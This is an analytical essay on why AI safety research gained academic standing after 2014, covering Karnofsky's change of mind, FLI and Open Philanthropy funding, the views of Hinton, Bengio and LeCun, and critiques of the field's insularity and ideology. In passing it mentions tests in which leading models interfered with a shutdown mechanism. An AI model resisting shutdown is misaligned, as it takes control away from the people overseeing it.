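*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports that funding has increased but remains inadequate, and that the field is still short of researchers with the necessary technical skills. Professors have to train those researchers, and a doctoral student who started in autumn 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release, would typically finish in about 2028.

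## Why the field's standing changed

Machine learning researchers took Russell's argument much more seriously in 2022 than in 2016, and safety papers, courses and posts multiplied over roughly the same period. The endorsements of 2014 and 2015 came before most of this, but so did several other things that could have had the same effect. Each possible cause implies something about when opinion should have changed and who should have changed first:

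| Explanation | When standing should rise | Who should change first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement by respected researchers | Soon after January 2015 | People who rely on experts' judgement, such as donors and students |
| Restatement as ordinary research problems | From 2016, as papers appear | Researchers looking for problems, whatever they think of superintelligence |
| New money | A few years after the first grants | Grantees and their students |
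| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | From late 2014, before the open letter | Readers of the book |
| Progress in AI | After big advances, above all ChatGPT | People who build the systems |

### How a sceptical funder changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, first heard about AI risk in 2007 and doubted it for years. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises what persuaded him, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details. He had assumed that if the risk were real, people with relevant expertise would say so. He took their silence as a sign that they had a good counterargument and weren't bothering to give it. By 2012 he thought the counterargument was that future AI could be a tool that informs people rather than an agent that acts by itself.

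In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the risk, or afraid of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. By June 2014 his best guess was that researchers were neglecting something worth working on.

Bostrom's book came out soon afterwards, and Karnofsky calls its publication and reception his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it in advance and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The critics did not convince Karnofsky, and none of those he read used his distinction between tools and agents.

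Reports from the San Juan conference then persuaded him that there was no strong counterargument that he hadn't heard. The open letter influenced him less, because he thought it too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom. Progress in reinforcement learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and progress in deep learning made him doubt that people could see how a system reached its decisions.

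Karnofsky wrote this in 2016, when his organisation was already funding the field, so he may remember events as tidier than they were. His note from June 2014 suggests he was leaning this way before the book appeared. Still, his account contains the nearest thing to an experiment on whether endorsement mattered. MIRI had made similar arguments for years without persuading people like him, but they listened to Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of endorsement, because Karnofsky also found Bostrom clearer and more careful, and deep learning had advanced in the meantime.

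Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he should be slower to treat a lack of endorsements as evidence against an argument. This is a little lopsided, since Russell's agreement had helped persuade him. If an endorsement makes a claim more likely to be true, its absence must make it at least slightly less likely. He could reply that he had learned why the experts were silent, which is a fair answer if he was right about their reasons.

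### From signatures to grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the first link between the letter and the money in its July 2015 press release, which Kumar posted. The release said that seeing such widespread agreement among AI researchers "moved Elon Musk to seed the research program", though he was already worried about AI.

His gift then drew in Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had briefly wondered whether the letter and the gift meant that the subject was no longer neglected, and so less attractive to fund. But Open Philanthropy saw FLI's competition as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and added money. A year later it paid for Russell's center at Berkeley, partly because of his seniority and reputation in the field.

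Endorsements did lead to funding, at least according to the people who gave and received it. It is less certain that the funding led to academic legitimacy. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says the competition prompted researchers in neighbouring areas to consider safety and increased its "perceived legitimacy", but that the size of these effects was unclear. Open Philanthropy also thought that a DARPA programme on explainable AI might be connected to the competition, but had no specific information.

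Grant money may have affected careers. The timing fits, because students who started doctorates around 2016 were ready for academic posts a few years later. But few of the thousands of researchers who answered the later surveys could have received such a grant, so the money cannot directly explain their opinions.

### What moved other researchers

Restatement fits the survey answers better. Researchers came to value work on Russell's problem more, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5%, as one would expect if they had found a respectable research problem without becoming more afraid. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda, and most of the growth in safety papers came after it was published.

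However, restatement is hard to separate from endorsement because Russell did both. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his *Human Compatible*, the reviewer values the book partly as proof that leading scientists now take the subject seriously, and adds that Russell makes superintelligence sound normal by starting with problems in present-day systems. A reader who finds this convincing may be responding to the argument, to Russell's reputation, or to both.

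In his San Juan talk in January 2015, Selman said that progress in AI had already changed the mood in the field. Katja Grace's surveys allow a sharper test of the effect of progress, because ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Between those rounds, respondents' combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, but the share who called Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in the field, fell slightly. Shorter forecasts alone evidently did not lead respondents to rate the problem as more important, though the rapid progress between 2016 and 2022 may have done so.

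Research on fairness and other present harms offers a rough comparison. By 2025 it had produced about as many conference papers as safety research, without a gift from Musk or a famous book about superintelligence. One of its first groups dates from December 2014, a month before San Juan. Bo and colleagues say both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as people began to use AI systems in practice. AI safety would therefore probably have gained some standing without the events of 2015. It may have needed more help than fairness research, because fairness researchers could point to harms that had already happened.

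### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, all signed the open letter in January 2015. Hinton and Bengio began to warn of human extinction about eight years later, and LeCun never has. This suggests that signing the letter didn't mean they feared extinction, or lead them to fear it.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Part of his reason was that identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then pool what they learn by sharing their connection strengths, which human brains cannot do.

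Bengio signed FLI's call for a pause in training the most powerful systems in March 2023. He has said that ChatGPT made him revise his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades. He had known Russell's argument since at least 2019, when he took part in a public Facebook exchange in which Russell put it to LeCun, but the argument alone had not been enough to make him warn the public.

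LeCun saw the same progress and drew a different conclusion. In 2023 he called the warnings "preposterously ridiculous", according to an article that The Living Library reposted. He thinks language models understand too little of the physical world, and plan too poorly, to lead to human-level intelligence, a claim that is harder to defend at the end of 2026 than it was in 2023. He also expects engineers to build safeguards into the objectives of more capable machines. This is much the same as his 2016 argument about engineering mistakes, and better AI does not settle it either way.

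LeCun worked for Meta, which had a commercial reason to play down the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar reasons, but they still signed the 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, objected in the same article that there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre that helped to organise the San Juan conference, answers this kind of dismissal in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His rule is sensible, but applying it requires some idea of the probability, which was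 Whittaker's point. There is more evidence now, such as tests in which leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, although those tests fall far short of showing that AI would cause extinction.

Different people seem to have changed their minds for different reasons. Endorsement mattered most to donors, who found the technical arguments hard to judge, while Hinton and Bengio, who could judge them, responded mostly to progress in AI. A larger number of researchers now accept the problem without expecting disaster, most plausibly because it was restated. Bostrom's book probably influenced donors and the press more than it directly influenced AI researchers, though Karnofsky heard that many of its points were new to people in the field.

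### Experts and celebrities

Haydn Belfield explains the influence of AI researchers by describing them as an epistemic community, a network of experts with recognised authority, shared beliefs and common policy aims. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses the term broadly enough to include campaigners and some technology workers. Such a community is more likely to persuade governments and companies when:

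- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- its members have access to decision-makers;
- the subject suits technical treatment and there are respected data;
- they act early, before the terms of the debate are fixed;
- they are more credible and united than their opponents.

Belfield thinks AI researchers largely met these conditions. They also had bargaining power, because companies were competing for a small number of skilled people. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, an American military programme, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

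This explanation fits weapons and company policy well. It fits superintelligence less well, because AI researchers were divided on the subject and had no comparable data. It also covers only how experts influence non-experts, whereas academic legitimacy depends on how experts influence each other.

Belfield calls the San Juan conference a landmark event, but he was not a detached observer. He worked at the Cambridge centre and was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, one of the new institutions he lists. The Future of Life Institute was even less detached, and its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) cites a Washington Post article that described 2015 as the year the beneficial AI movement went mainstream, and says the conference helped to launch that process. But the press was already interested in December 2014, when the World Economic Forum described the media as "buzzing" about existential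 risk and attributed this to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book.

Vassilis Galanos gives such outsiders a larger role. In a study covering 2014 to 2018, Galanos argues that the prestigious people who warned about AI were undeniably experts in other fields, but that their knowledge of AI "remains questionable". In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos draws on a sociological theory in which groups interpret a technology differently and compete to define it.

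His account fits the press coverage, in which Hawking overshadowed Russell. It also suggests that celebrities may have helped the subject's standing by annoying the experts. Selman said the open letter was meant to calm the public, so some researchers may have signed partly to take the subject back from Hawking and Musk. This explanation does not apply to 2023, when Hinton and Bengio were giving the warnings. We also cannot tell whether the fear is justified from the history of how it spread.

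### A close-knit community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors also describe an epistemic community, but a much smaller one. It consists of overlapping circles of people interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today). Online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions hold these circles together. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the community's advice, join an AI company and then read safety papers on the community's forum.

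Money helps the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded many such projects through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to get out of teaching for a semester, without asking what ideological project was behind the money.

If the critics are right, agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert is twice as likely to endorse a risk if it is real than if it is not. Endorsements from ten experts who judge independently should multiply the odds that the risk is real by 1,024 (2^10), while endorsements from ten who all take their opinion from the same forum should only double them.

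The events of 2015 and 2016 give this criticism some support. Open Philanthropy co-funded FLI's grants, helped pay for the first of Grace's surveys and was the main initial funder of Russell's center. It judged that eight of FLI's 37 grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, sat on FLI's review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four won grants. Amodei later co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and co-founded Anthropic, which, according to Wiblin, Karnofsky has since joined. These people's judgements of each other's work are not independent, though a new field is bound to be small and none of this is evidence of misconduct.

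Supporters concede much of this. Karnofsky wrote that the attention AI risk had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)" due to effective altruists, and he called them the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, leaving behind academia's problems but perhaps also some of its strengths. Bo and colleagues report that the field has since broadened in response to such criticism, for example into technical work on governance.

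The whole change in standing is harder to explain this way. Russell raised the question in his textbook in 1995, more than a decade before effective altruism had a name. Hinton and Bengio made their careers in mainstream AI, and most of the researchers in Grace's surveys had published at large conferences.

### The goal of building AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the aim as well as the community. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say the movement retains discriminatory attitudes from that tradition, builds systems that harm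 marginalised groups and centralise power, and uses talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

Torres spent ten years in the movement, partly working on AI safety. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres argued that profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why anyone founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Their founders had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction.

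DeepMind's three founders helped to organise the San Juan conference, and Musk and Sutskever, who both attended, went on to co-found OpenAI. If the belief that superintelligence will decide humanity's future leads people to build it as well as to study its dangers, warnings that spread this belief may increase the risk.

Torres goes too far in claiming that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. In 1951 Turing was discussing machines that outthink people, and Russell says the leaders of AI had always aimed at human-level machines. These ideologies more plausibly explain why particular start-ups pursued AGI when most academics thought it remote.

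An idea's origins also can't show whether it is true. Anyone can check Russell's argument about neglected variables without holding any view about transhumanism. A field's origins may still affect which harms its researchers notice. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the charge of ties to eugenics, and objects that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the affected communities.

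*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) answers part of this criticism by reviewing the research and finding it much broader than existential risk. This finding is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI safety is only about extinction, but the review contains little about who founded and funded the field. The finding also depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple definition of AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They find this definition in tension with how safety researchers talk, since many describe their goal as preventing catastrophes.

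The two sides' proposals are closer than their quarrel suggests. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI. FLI asked only for more research in 2015, but in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
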